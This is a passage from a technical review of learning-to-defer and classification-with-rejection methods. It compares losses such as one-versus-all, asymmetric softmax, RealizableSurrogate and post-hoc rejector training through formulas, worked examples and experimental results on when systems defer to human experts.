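Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, showed that this happens in practice. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the other five. The estimate exceeded 1 on 39.4% of test images, although the expert's true accuracy was never above 0.75. Using $u$ itself as the estimate is worse, since even at the optimum it would be 0.5 for a perfect expert.

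None of this matters if the system only compares scores. If $s$ is the output for the top class, the matching estimate of that class's probability is $s/(1-u)$. Both estimates have the same denominator, so the expert's is higher exactly when $u>s$, and the loss remains Bayes-consistent. But an impossible estimate can still be a sign of bad scores. When $u$ exceeds one half, it also exceeds every class output, so the system defers. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the system must therefore have deferred at least 39.4% of the images to an expert who was at best 75% accurate. Networks of this type, trained only to classify, usually get more than 90% of CIFAR-10 images right, so a well-trained classifier probably wouldn't have needed many of those deferrals.

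The size of the estimate matters when someone adds a fee after training. If the outputs are 0.55 for deferral and 0.40 for the top class, the estimated accuracies are 1.22 for the expert and 0.89 for the model, an apparent advantage of 0.33. With a fee of 0.2 the system would defer, but if the model's estimate is right, even a perfect expert would have an advantage of only 0.11. Capping the estimate at 1 prevents this mistake, but the system still treats the expert as infallible. If the expert's true accuracy is 0.9, the advantage is only 0.01, and the system would wrongly defer at a fee of 0.05.

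A limit on the number of consultations causes a similar problem. Suppose a second input has outputs of 0.30 for deferral and 0.12 for the top class, which give an apparent advantage of 0.26. If only one consultation is left, the system will use it on the first input, where the true advantage is at most 0.11. A fixed threshold can also fail, since a hospital that accepts a single reading only if the radiologist is at least 95% likely to be right would skip second opinions it needs.

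### One yes-or-no question per class

Verma and Nalisnick's remedy was the one-versus-all (OvA) loss. The network answers $K+1$ separate yes-or-no questions: whether the input belongs to each of the $K$ classes, and whether the expert is right. Each score $g_i$ becomes a probability through the logistic function $\sigma(g)=1/(1+e^{-g})$, and the loss is

$$
\begin{aligned}
L={}&-\log\sigma(g_y)-\sum_{y'\neq y}\log\big(1-\sigma(g_{y'})\big)\\
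&-\mathbf{1}[m=y]\log\sigma(g_{K+1})-\mathbf{1}[m\neq y]\log\big(1-\sigma(g_{K+1})\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line trains the estimate of the probability that the expert is correct, $\sigma(g_{K+1})$, which always lies between 0 and 1. Since every score passes through the same increasing function, the system can still decide by comparing scores. Verma and Nalisnick proved that the loss is Bayes-consistent. Its drawback is that the class probabilities need not add up to 1, because the network estimates each one separately.

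The expected calibration error is the average gap between the estimated probability that the expert is right and how often the expert is right. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, it was 7.58% for the softmax loss, with estimates capped at 1, and 3.01% for OvA. Another experiment used skin-lesion images in seven categories, with a second network as the expert. This network was right 74% of the time and had patient information that the classifier did not. The distance between the predicted and true distributions of the expert's error was 26.7 for softmax and 8.0 for OvA.

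Verma and Nalisnick also compared accuracy on the images that each system kept. OvA was more accurate at most levels of coverage, most clearly when the system kept only 20% to 30% of the images. They suggest that better calibration helped OvA choose which images to keep, but they did not test this separately.

### A softmax that treats deferral differently

Verma and Nalisnick blamed the softmax for the impossible estimates of the expert's accuracy. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, by Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), instead traced them to symmetric losses, which treat deferral exactly like another class. The class probabilities must sum to 1, but the expert's accuracy is separate from them and can be anything from 0 to 1. Cao and colleagues proved that every symmetric loss of the extra-class kind leads to an estimate with no upper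 limit. Any bounded estimate from such a loss is this unbounded one with its impossible values replaced.

Their asymmetric softmax (ASM) applies an ordinary softmax to the $K$ classes alone and gives deferral its own formula:

$$
\hat q=\frac{e^{g_{K+1}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K+1}e^{g_i}-\max_{y\le K}e^{g_y}} .
$$

The denominator of the expert's estimated accuracy leaves out the top class so that comparing scores gives the same decision as comparing probabilities. If $a$ is the exponential of the top class's score, $d$ is the exponential of the deferral score, and $S$ is the sum of the exponentials for the remaining classes, then the top class has probability $a/(a+S)$ and the expert's estimated accuracy is $d/(d+S)$. The second is larger exactly when $d>a$. The loss adds cross-entropy on the true class to a yes-or-no loss on whether the expert is right, and it is Bayes-consistent.

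Both OvA and ASM also widen the gap between the best class score and the deferral score on easy inputs. Suppose the top class has a probability of 0.99 and the expert is right 90% of the time. The gap is only $\ln(0.99/0.9)$, about 0.1, under the symmetric softmax loss, but $\ln 11$, about 2.4, under OvA and ASM. If networks make errors of similar size in their scores under all three losses, the symmetric loss will produce far more needless deferrals on such inputs.

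Cao and colleagues tested the losses on CIFAR-100. The expert was right 94% or 75% of the time on the first 20, 40 or 60 classes and guessed on the rest. The table gives the system's error, its coverage and the calibration error of its estimate of the expert's accuracy, all as percentages.

| Expert | Symmetric softmax | OvA | ASM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% on 20 classes | 24.6, 77.7, 4.9 | 25.6, 90.4, 4.4 | 24.5, 98.2, 4.6 |
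| 94% on 60 classes | 18.7, 40.3, 11.1 | 19.6, 70.4, 7.3 | 19.3, 84.7, 6.0 |
| 75% on 20 classes | 25.5, 86.5, 5.1 | 25.9, 93.1, 4.8 | 24.6, 98.9, 4.3 |
| 75% on 60 classes | 24.1, 60.3, 18.7 | 22.8, 79.8, 6.1 | 22.5, 92.6, 5.6 |

On 60 classes with the 94% expert, the symmetric softmax system deferred 44 more images per 100 than ASM and made 0.6 fewer errors. That is 0.014 fewer errors per extra deferral, and the difference in error is small enough to be chance. Because the expert was free, training gave the system no reason to avoid deferrals that made no difference, but with almost any fee the extra deferrals would count as over-deferral. With the 75% expert, also on 60 classes, the symmetric system deferred 32 more images per 100 than ASM and made 1.6 more errors, so it was worse even with a free expert.

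ASM may have deferred too little to the expert who is 94% accurate on 60 classes, since that expert could probably have corrected more of the classifier's mistakes.

The classifiers themselves also account for part of the difference. When Cao and colleagues limited deferral to 10% of images, again with the 94% expert on 60 classes, the error was 59% for symmetric softmax, 32% for OvA and 23% for ASM. The limit forced the symmetric softmax system to classify images it would otherwise have deferred, about half of the total. The rise in its total error implies that it got at least four fifths of these wrong, and correcting its confidence would not have fixed those answers.

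Better calibration doesn't always mean less deferral either. On a hate-speech dataset, a symmetric one-versus-all loss had a calibration error of 1.8%, against 4.0% for symmetric softmax, but almost the same coverage, about 70%. On ImageNet-16H, a set of distorted photographs with human answers, Verma and Nalisnick's OvA loss had half the calibration error of symmetric softmax but lower coverage, 22% against 26%. ASM had the highest coverage on both datasets, 82% and 39%, and the lowest average error.

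### Rejecting without estimating probabilities

Chow's rule doesn't require exact probabilities, and Charoenphakdee and colleagues built a method on this fact. They train one binary classifier per class to separate that class from all the others, and they weight the two possible mistakes differently. A false positive has a weight of $1-c$ and a false negative has a weight of $c$. If the class has probability $\eta$, a positive prediction has an expected loss of $(1-c)(1-\eta)$, and a negative prediction has an expected loss of $c\eta$. The positive prediction has the lower expected loss exactly when $\eta>1-c$.

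The scores come from a single network with $K$ outputs, trained with

$$
L=c\,\phi(g_y)+(1-c)\sum_{y'\neq y}\phi(-g_{y'}) .
$$

The system answers if exactly one score is positive and rejects if none or several are. Ideal classifiers would never give several positive scores when $c<1/2$, because two classes can't both have a probability above one half. The method is Bayes-consistent with any binary loss $\phi$ that is consistent for ordinary classification. These losses include the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-z)$, and the sigmoid loss, $1/(1+e^{z})$, neither of which yields probability estimates.

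When the training labels were correct, the hinge version of the ensemble often avoided the excess rejections of the extra-class method. On Twonorm, a synthetic two-class problem, with $c=0.1$, the extra-class method rejected 51% of inputs and had a loss of 0.051. The ensemble rejected 6% and had a loss of 0.013. On Fashion-MNIST, the two methods performed about equally.

In a harder test, Charoenphakdee and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training labels at random. Even when an input's class is certain, its training label is then correct only 75% of the time. A learner that fits these labels correctly will give no class a probability above 0.75, so by Chow's rule it should reject every input whenever $c$ is below 0.25. The table gives the system loss and the share of inputs rejected at $c=0.1$. KMNIST is a set of handwritten Japanese characters.

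| Dataset (classes) | Threshold | Extra class | Ensemble, hinge | Ensemble, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twonorm (2) | 0.043, 27% | 0.086, 86% | 0.100, 100% | 0.016, 11% |
| Phishing (2) | 0.065, 35% | 0.091, 91% | 0.100, 100% | 0.086, 63% |
| MNIST (10) | 0.013, 0% | 0.079, 79% | 0.079, 77% | 0.005, 2% |
| Fashion-MNIST (10) | 0.098, 0% | 0.084, 84% | 0.094, 92% | 0.053, 14% |
| KMNIST (10) | 0.079, 1% | 0.084, 83% | 0.087, 81% | 0.028, 14% |

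The hinge version behaves much as the calculation predicts. On Twonorm it rejected every input at $c=0.1$, 62% at 0.25 and 6% at 0.4. Gisette, a two-class set of handwritten digits, was an exception. At $c=0.1$ the hinge version rejected only 14% of its inputs and misclassified 26% of the rest. Gisette has 5,000 features and about 3,500 training examples, so a linear model can probably fit the flipped labels as if they were correct.

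The sigmoid version had the lowest loss on every dataset in the table except Phishing. On KMNIST, the extra-class method rejected 69 more inputs per 100 but prevented only 1.4 more errors, or 0.02 per extra rejection. Charoenphakdee and colleagues say that symmetric losses, for which $\phi(z)+\phi(-z)$ is constant, have an advantage when labels are wrong. But Bayes-consistency doesn't explain the sigmoid version's result, because at $c=0.1$ a model that exactly minimized its loss on the flipped labels would also reject everything. Training must therefore have ended well short of that minimum.

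The sigmoid version can also reject too few samples. With correct labels at $c=0.1$, it rejected 9% of Fashion-MNIST images and had a loss of 0.055, while the hinge version rejected 26% and had a loss of 0.038. Raising $c$ to 0.4 left the sigmoid version's rejection rate almost unchanged, so the designer has little control over how much it rejects.

### When the expert changes after training

Even a well-calibrated estimate of the expert's accuracy goes out of date if that accuracy changes. A radiologist who is right 92% of the time and charges a fee of 0.05 should receive images for which the model's top probability is below 0.87. If tiredness lowers the radiologist's accuracy to 82%, the cutoff should fall to 0.77. A system that keeps the old cutoff will still defer an image at 0.85, for an expected loss of 0.23 instead of the model's 0.15.

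Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. To adapt to such changes, Mou and colleagues tried two designs. One has a separate deferral score for each step of a working session. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one input to the next, including whether the expert was right on the most recent case with feedback.

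They tested both on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts, whose accuracy over 50 steps followed that of three real annotators. When expert accuracy changed in the same way in training and testing, the recurrent design raised system accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7% for the annotator with the sharpest decline, and from 93.9% to 94.8% for the steadiest. Most of the gain came from knowing the pattern in advance, since removing all feedback on the expert's answers lowered system accuracy by at most 0.36 points.

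Mou and colleagues then changed the expert without retraining the systems. When the expert's accuracy dropped by 15 points for five steps, the recurrent design's advantage over a standard system shrank from 2.15 to 0.74 points for one annotator and from 0.90 to 0.15 for another. They explain that a model relying on the expert's usual accuracy defers too often during the dip. Feedback became more useful as the dip deepened, but it added at most 0.58 points. Once the expert recovered, the advantage returned to its usual size.

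Changes beyond the end of the trained pattern were riskier. The researchers added ten steps and held the expert's accuracy 10 points below its last trained value. For one annotator, the recurrent design did 1.6 points worse than the standard system that ignores time. The design with separate scores reused its last score and still outperformed the standard system for all three annotators, by 0.2 points for that same annotator and by more than 9 for the annotator with the sharpest decline.

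These experiments did not penalize deferral, and the simulated expert was equally accurate on every image at a given step. They measured how the changes affected accuracy, so the number of needless deferrals is unknown. Feedback also works better against over-deferral than under-deferral, because the system gets the expert's results only on the inputs it defers. If it defers too often to a tired expert, it soon collects evidence of the decline, but if it has almost stopped deferring, it can't detect that the expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues therefore suggest occasionally deferring an input to check.

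## Training both parts together when the model is limited

Better calibration can correct a model's inaccurate estimates of its own accuracy or the expert's, but it helps less when the model is too small to classify every input well. Such a model will make mistakes on some inputs, and its training determines which ones. Training the predictor and the rejector together can shift those mistakes to inputs that the expert will handle. But a predictor that stops learning from those inputs may never become accurate enough to classify them without the expert.

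### What a small model gains

*When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) discusses an example adapted from Gagan Bansal and colleagues. The predictor has to separate 35 points into two classes with a straight line, and the expert is always right. The most accurate line classifies 24 points correctly, and the system must then reject 20 points to get 34 right overall. Another line classifies only 21 correctly, but the system can then get 34 right by rejecting 15. At a rejection cost of 0.1, the system loss is 0.086 with the first line and 0.071 with the second. The first line leads to five extra rejections because the designer chose it without considering the rejector.

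Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, worked out how large this disadvantage can be. They compared joint training with staged training, which finds the most accurate predictor first and then the best rejector for it. They measured the complexity of a family of functions by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, it is 3. If $d_h$ is the VC dimension of the predictors and $d_r$ that of the rejectors, the worst-case gap $\Delta$ in system error satisfies

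$$
\frac{1}{d_h+1}\;\le\;\Delta\;\le\;\frac{d_r}{d_h}.
$$

For any families of that complexity, some combination of data and expert makes staged training worse by at least the lower limit. The upper limit holds for well-chosen families. With $d_h=10$ and $d_r=1$, the gap is between 0.091 and 0.1, and with $d_h=1000$ and $d_r=10$, it is between 0.001 and 0.01. If the rejector is as complex as the predictor, the upper limit is 1, which excludes no possible gap. The theorem applies to problems with two classes, no penalty for deferring to the expert, and unlimited data.

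To illustrate the theorem, Charusaie and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with an expert who was perfect on five classes and guessed on the other five. As they enlarged the classifier but not the rejector, joint training's advantage in system accuracy shrank, as predicted. They did not report deferral rates, so the staged systems, which were less accurate, could have deferred either too much or too little.

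Joint training also needs the expert's answer on every example, whereas staged training can fit the predictor to examples the expert has not labelled. When the expert had labelled only a small share of the images, staged training was more accurate. Pretraining the joint system on the remaining images narrowed the gap but did not close it.

### How rejection can deprive the predictor of data

Li and colleagues studied regression, where the model predicts a number and the loss is the squared error. The expected loss of a predictor $f$ on input $x$ has two parts:

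$$
\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f(x))^2\mid x\big]=\big(f(x)-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid x).
$$

Training can remove the first part, which is the predictor's own error, but no predictor can remove the second, which is noise. The rejector responds only to their sum.

Suppose the rejection cost is 1 and the noise on some group of inputs is 0.2. Early in training, the predictor is off by 1.5 on this group, so its expected loss is 1.5² + 0.2 = 2.45, and the rejector rejects the whole group. If the predictor then learns only from accepted inputs, it never improves on these. Rejecting them remains correct for this predictor, but a trained one would have a loss of 0.2, which is 0.8 less than the rejection cost. Both parts have to change to reduce the system's loss, because retraining the predictor has no effect while the group is rejected, and accepting the group with the current predictor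 would raise the loss on each input from 1 to 2.45.

Li and colleagues proved that such traps exist even when both parts can be any functions and training uses the true distribution, as long as the noise is below $c$ on some inputs and above it on others. More data or a larger model would therefore not remove them.

One remedy is no-rejection learning, which trains the predictor on every example as if there were no reject option and then fits the rejector. It is optimal under a condition called weak realizability: the family of predictors must contain the true average, $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x]$. That predictor is the best one for every possible rejector, so the designer can find it without knowing which inputs the system will reject. The condition is called weak because it allows for noise and doesn't require any system to have zero loss. In classification, the corresponding condition is that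 the family contains the ideal classifier. In the 35-point example, a curved boundary fits all the points well enough to remove the conflict between the two straight lines.

When the condition fails, a weaker guarantee remains. If $\hat f$ is the trained predictor, $R(x)$ its true expected loss on input $x$, and $\hat R(x)$ the rejector's estimate of that loss, then the system loss exceeds its optimum by at most

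$$
\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(x)-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x])^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[|\hat R(x)-R(x)|\big].
$$

If the two terms are 0.05 and 0.10, the system is within 0.15 of the best possible. The first term can be large when the model is small, which is also when joint training can help most.

### Evidence for the loop

Li and colleagues tested Differentiable Triage, a method by Nastaran Okati and colleagues, on eight public datasets. In each round, the method trains the predictor only on examples where the predictor's loss is lower than the expert's, or in this setting lower than the rejection cost $c$. It rejected 100% of test inputs on every dataset at all four rejection costs they tried.

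The table shows the system loss at $c=2$, where rejecting everything gives a loss of 2. The methods in the first two columns of results use a network trained on all the data. The first method estimates the expected loss on a new input from the losses on similar validation inputs, and the second uses a trained rejection layer. SelectiveNet trains a rejection layer together with the predictor, but gives half the weight in its training loss to an auxiliary output that learns from every example.

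| Dataset | All data, similar inputs (rejected) | All data, trained layer | SelectiveNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.23 (1%) | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Solar | 0.32 (7%) | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Forest | 1.06 (31%) | 2.58 | 2.17 |
| Energy | 1.13 (40%) | 1.64 | 1.39 |
| Housing | 1.43 (57%) | 4.27 | 2.47 |
| Airfoil | 1.50 (64%) | 2.06 | 1.84 |
| Parkinsons | 1.51 (64%) | 2.67 | 1.97 |
| Concrete | 1.75 (80%) | 2.02 | 3.16 |

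On the wine data, a network that learned from every example needed to reject only 1% of inputs, so nearly all of Triage's rejections there were unnecessary. Li and colleagues suggest that Triage's predictor overfitted the few examples it trained on and made large errors on new inputs, so the system rejected almost everything. The loop would produce this result, but they did not record how the training set or the rejection rate changed from round to round. Triage's designers had also built it for a limit on the rejection rate, so Li and colleagues had to adapt it to a fixed cost, which may have contributed to the high rejection rate.

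Much of the improvement in the first column must come from the better rejector, not just from learning from all the data. When the same approach used the trained rejection layer, its loss was higher than SelectiveNet's on five of the eight datasets.

A second experiment isolates the effect of the training data more cleanly by comparing SelectiveNet with a version that had no auxiliary output and learned only from accepted inputs. Rejection was limited to 10%, 20% or 30%. The usual version had the lower error on accepted inputs in 16 of 24 comparisons, mostly by less than the variation between runs. On the concrete data with a 10% limit, its error was 56, compared with 71 for the other version. These results give some support to the first step of the loop, in which a predictor gets worse because it learns from fewer inputs. They cannot test the second step, in which the worse predictor leads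 to more rejections, because the limit held the rejection rate nearly constant.

### A guarantee for limited models

Bayes-consistency assumes unrestricted functions, so it cannot be used to decide whether to train a limited predictor and rejector jointly. Realizable consistency is a guarantee for limited models that applies when some predictor and rejector in the available families together have zero system loss. A surrogate is realizable-consistent if minimising it over those families then always gives such a pair.

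Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, proved that Mozannar and Sontag's extra-class loss lacks this property. Their counterexample has four groups of inputs:

| Group | Share of inputs | True class | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/8 | 0 | right |
| B | 1/4 | 1 | wrong |
| C | 1/8 | 0 | wrong |
| D | 1/4 | 2 | wrong |

The model is so limited that each output, including deferral, can have a high score in only one group. It can still handle all four groups perfectly if it defers group A and uses the three class outputs for B, C and D. But the extra-class loss includes the term $-\log s_y$ for every example, so it penalises a low score for class 0 in group A even if the system defers that group. Since A is three times as large as C, the loss is lower if class 0 has its high score in A. With high scores of 3 and all others at 0, groups A and C contribute 1.25 to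 the loss in the perfect arrangement and 0.73 when class 0 has its high score in A, while B and D contribute equally in both.

In the alternative, no output has a high score in group C, so the system guesses among three classes and gets 8.3% of all inputs wrong. These errors occur because the predictor used its capacity on inputs the expert could have handled. They are neither over-deferral nor under-deferral, since the expert is wrong on group C too. If ties went to deferral instead, the system would send all of group C to the expert, who is always wrong there, and this needless deferral would raise the error to 12.5%.

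The same term protects the predictor from the loop, because it keeps the predictor training on inputs that the system defers. Dropping the term from the loss saves capacity but removes this protection.

### An exact method and the RealizableSurrogate loss

Finding a good linear predictor and rejector is hard even when a perfect pair exists. Mozannar and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can always find a pair with an error noticeably below one half. If the expert always answers 0, the system outputs 1 only where the predictor outputs 1 and the rejector does not defer. Learning the pair then amounts to learning the intersection of two half-spaces, which was already known to be hard. By contrast, a single linear classifier that separates two classes perfectly is easy to find when one exists.

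They therefore wrote the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be whole numbers. For example $i$, let $t_i$ be 1 if the predictor is wrong, $r_i$ be 1 if the system defers, and $b_i$ be 1 if the expert is wrong. The program minimises

$$
\sum_i \big[\max(0,\,t_i-r_i)+r_i b_i\big],
$$

with constraints that make $t_i$ and $r_i$ agree with two linear functions. The first term counts an error by the predictor only if the system keeps the input. Using a maximum avoids multiplying two unknowns, so standard solvers can handle the problem. A fee for the expert would only add $c_0r_i$ to each term. The method minimises the training error exactly, but the solving time grows with the number of examples.

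For larger problems and neural networks they proposed the RealizableSurrogate loss:

$$
L=-2\log_2\big(s_y+\mathbf{1}[m=y]\,s_{K+1}\big).
$$

The loss depends only on the probability of the true class when the expert is wrong, and on the combined probability of the true class and deferral when the expert is right. In the second case, the split between the two doesn't matter, so the predictor can ignore inputs that it defers to a correct expert. In the four-group example with high scores of 3, groups A and C now contribute 0.15 to the loss in the perfect arrangement and 0.55 in the alternative.

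The loss is realizable-consistent if multiplying all of a model's scores by a constant gives another available model, as it does for linear models and many neural networks. In a perfect system, the highest score always belongs to the true class or to deferral to a correct expert. Multiplying the scores by a large enough number brings the loss as close to zero as desired without changing the decisions. The loss is never smaller than the system's error, so a minimum of zero means zero errors. The loss isn't convex, so training could stop at a poor local minimum, but Mozannar and colleagues found that gradient descent reached zero training error on linear problems with a perfect solution.

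Mozannar and colleagues tested the exact program and RealizableSurrogate on synthetic data with 30 features. A random half-space determined which inputs to defer. For those inputs, the classes were random, with equal probability, and the expert was always right. For the rest, a linear classifier could be perfect and the expert was wrong 30% of the time. Both methods came close to zero error. In their summary of results on data with a perfect solution, RealizableSurrogate was 97.9% accurate, the one-versus-all loss 91.8% and the extra-class loss 89.1%. Mozannar and colleagues write that all other methods failed, but in the same summary the loss of Madras and colleagues, which is also realizable-consistent, reached 99.2%.

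They did not report deferral rates for these failures. If the summary used the same expert, the extra-class system's 10.9% error could come from needlessly deferring 36% of inputs, at an average of 0.3 errors each, or from wrongly keeping 22%, at an average of 0.5 errors each. It could also come from a poor predictor or a mixture of all three.

With noise added so that no perfect pair existed, the best possible error was 7.5%. With 1,000 training examples, the exact program had an error of 11.2%, RealizableSurrogate 17.8% and the extra-class loss 21.4%.

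The advantage largely disappeared on real data. For these tests, Mozannar and colleagues added ordinary cross-entropy on all examples, because a predictor that ignores deferred inputs can be very inaccurate on them and learns from less data. This version is no longer realizable-consistent. They compared it with a classifier trained on all the data, with a confidence threshold chosen to maximise system accuracy. On nine tasks with real human answers, the jointly trained system was more accurate on four and less accurate on five, mostly by about a percentage point or less. Most of these tasks used pretrained networks, so joint training may have had little room to improve accuracy.

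On two other chest X-ray tasks, no method produced a system more accurate than the human alone, and the RealizableSurrogate system deferred to the human. This is reasonable when consulting the human is free, but if there were a fee, many of these deferrals could become over-deferral.

### Losses with both guarantees

Mozannar and colleagues could not determine whether their loss was also Bayes-consistent. Anqi Mao, Mehryar Mohri and Yutao Zhong took up the question in *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*. Let $k$ be the full cost of deferring an example. Their family of losses is

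$$
L=k\,\Psi(s_y)+(1-k)\,\Psi(s_y+s_{K+1}),
$$

where $\Psi$ is a decreasing function. If each $\Psi$ is replaced by 1 when its outputs do not include the system's decision and by 0 when they do, the formula gives the system loss exactly: 0 for a correct answer, $k$ for deferral and $k+(1-k)=1$ for a wrong answer. With $\Psi(t)=-\log t$ and no fee, it is RealizableSurrogate apart from a constant factor.

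They proved that this version is both Bayes-consistent and realizable-consistent, but in the proof they treated the expert's answer as a fixed function of the input. Such an expert can't be more accurate than the ideal classifier, which could give the same answers. A radiologist can be more accurate than the ideal classifier if they also read the patient's records, which the classifier doesn't see.

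Suppose two classes have probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35, and the expert is right 70% of the time whichever class is true. The average loss is lowest when the outputs are 0.44 for the likelier class, 0.19 for the other class and 0.37 for deferral. The system therefore answers, although the expert is more accurate. With this kind of expert, the loss is not Bayes-consistent and leads to too little deferral, even with unlimited data. The same formula with a fixed rejection cost of 0.3 also leads to too little rejection. On a two-class problem, the system rejects only when its chance of error is above about 0.40, instead of 0.3.

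The version with $\Psi(t)=1-t$, which corresponds to mean absolute error, avoids this. It simplifies to

$$
L=1-s_y-(1-k)\,s_{K+1}.
$$

On average, each class output has a weight of $\eta_y$ and deferral has a weight of $q-c_0$. The loss is lowest when all the probability goes to the output with the largest weight, which is the correct rule with or without a fee. The 2024 paper proves both guarantees for this version with any deferral cost up to 1. The drawback is that mean absolute error makes learning slow when there are many classes.

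The paper compared these losses on CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs labeled by people, and on a hate-speech dataset, with no added penalty for deferring to the expert. The table gives system accuracy and the share of inputs deferred, averaged over three runs.

| Loss | CIFAR-10H | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class, cross-entropy | 96.3%, 36% | 91.6%, 55% |
| One-versus-all | 96.3%, 32% | 92.2%, 41% |
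| RealizableSurrogate | 96.6%, 33% | 91.8%, 45% |
| New family, generalised cross-entropy | 96.8%, 23% | 92.2%, 42% |
| New family, mean absolute error | 96.6%, 23% | 92.0%, 47% |

On CIFAR-10H, the extra-class system deferred 12 more images per 100 than the new loss with generalised cross-entropy and was no more accurate, so the extra deferrals would be wasteful whatever the deferral fee. Realizable consistency cannot explain the difference, because RealizableSurrogate has that guarantee and still deferred a third of the images. One-versus-all also deferred the least on the hate-speech data without having the guarantee.

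Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended the losses to several experts. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) calls their work the most general consistency analysis of learning to defer. With two or more experts, their proof of realizable consistency no longer covers $-\log t$, but the mean-absolute-error version keeps both guarantees. On synthetic data with a perfect linear solution, that version came close to 100% accuracy, unlike earlier losses. Mao and colleagues reported no deferral rates for that test.

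On ordinary image datasets, the system deferred much more often with the new loss than with two earlier losses. It had two free experts, each always right on its own 30% of the classes and always wrong on the rest. On SVHN, the system deferred 73% of images with the new loss and was 96.1% accurate. With the earlier losses, it deferred 35% and 21% of images and was 95.9% and 95.8% accurate. Compared with the second of these, the new loss prevented only 0.006 errors per extra deferral. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, the system deferred 78% of images with the new loss, against 53% and 54% with the earlier ones, for at most half a percentage point more accuracy. The experts together covered only 60% of the classes, which are equally common in that dataset, so at least 18 images in every 100 went to an expert who was certain to be wrong.

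Mao and colleagues attribute the extra deferral to the realizable form of the loss. When an expert is right, the loss is the same whether the system assigns the probability to the true class or to that expert, so training does not favor the system's own answer over the expert's. On CIFAR-10, the system deferred 61% of images, close to the share of classes that the experts covered.

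## Fitting the rejector after the classifier

When a system trains its classifier and rejector together, a deferral fee can flatten the training labels and make the classifier underfit. Post-hoc methods avoid this by training the classifier without the fee and using the fee only to decide which inputs to defer. However, they lose some of the benefit of fitting a small classifier around the expert's strengths. Narasimhan and colleagues proposed two such methods in 2022. Threshold correction adds the fee to the decision rule, and rejector training adds it to the loss for a separate deferral score.

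### Adding the fee to the decision rule

The optimal deferral rule needs only the expert's accuracy $q(x)$, the classifier's top probability $p(x)$ and the fee $c_0$. Neither probability depends on the fee, so a network can learn both as if the expert were free. Narasimhan and colleagues train it with

$$
L=-\log p_y-\mathbf{1}[m=y]\log\sigma(g_{K+1})-\mathbf{1}[m\neq y]\log\big(1-\sigma(g_{K+1})\big),
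$$

where $p_y$ comes from a softmax over the $K$ classes alone and $\sigma(g_{K+1})$ is the estimate $\hat q$ of the expert's accuracy. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The other two come from the one-versus-all loss, which estimates the expert's accuracy better than the extra-class loss does but gives poorer class probabilities when there are many classes. After training, the system defers when

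$$
\hat q(x)-\hat p(x)\ge c_0 .
$$

In the earlier example with 100 classes and a fee of 0.1, the most likely class had a probability of 0.6 and the expert was right half the time. The extra-class loss left a gap of only 0.031 between the targets for answering and deferring. With threshold correction, the network can learn the two probabilities, 0.6 and 0.5, directly. Its estimates would have to be off by a combined 0.2 before the system deferred this input by mistake. If the fee changes, the designer only needs to change one number in the rule.

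The guarantee for this method limits the excess system loss to

$$
(1+c_0)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_y|\eta_y-\hat p_y|\Big]+2\,\mathbb{E}\big[|q-\hat q|\big].
$$

The first term measures the errors in the class probabilities, and the second measures the errors in the expert's estimated accuracy. The limit is 0.21 if the class errors add up to 0.10 on an average input, the estimate of the expert's accuracy is off by 0.05, and the fee is 0.1. The actual harm is usually much smaller, because an estimation error matters only if it changes a decision.

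### Training only the deferral score

A small classifier may be unable to produce good probabilities. Rejector training needs only to learn whether the classifier's expected error exceeds the price of deferring. It first trains a network with the extra-class loss of Mozannar and Sontag at zero fee, which causes no label smoothing. It then freezes the class scores and trains a deferral score $v(x)$, which is positive when the system should defer, with

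$$
L=\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y]\,\phi(v)+\big(c_0+\mathbf{1}[m\neq y]\big)\,\phi(-v),
$$

where $\phi(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$. The first term pushes the score up when the classifier is wrong. The second pushes it down in proportion to what deferring would cost.

| Classifier | Expert | Weight on deferring | Weight on keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0 | $c_0$ |
| wrong | right | 1 | $c_0$ |
| right | wrong | 0 | $1+c_0$ |
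| wrong | wrong | 1 | $1+c_0$ |

On an input where the classifier errs with probability $e$ and deferring has an expected cost of $k$, the best score $v$ satisfies $\sigma(v)=e/(e+k)$. The system defers when this value is above one half, which happens exactly when $e>k$. That is the correct rule for the given classifier, however weak it is. For the X-ray images with error probabilities of 0.03, 0.15 and 0.40, and a total expected cost of 0.13 for deferring to the radiologist, $\sigma(v)$ is 0.19, 0.54 and 0.75. The system keeps the first image and defers the other two. If the radiologist's fee rises by 0.03, the middle value falls to 0.48 and the system keeps that image too.

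With a free expert, the examples that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the decision. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* uses this fact to reduce the problem to ordinary two-class classification on the remaining examples.<br>

The reduction in that 2025 paper is for a free expert, and it would defer too often if someone added a fee later. Suppose that on some group of inputs the classifier and the expert are both right 95% of the time, only the expert is right 4% of the time, and only the classifier is right 1% of the time. The reduction keeps only the examples where one is right and the other is wrong, and among these deferring looks better by four to one. But deferring prevents only 0.03 errors per input, so it isn't worth a fee of 0.05. The full loss avoids this mistake because every example on which the two agree counts slightly towards not deferring.

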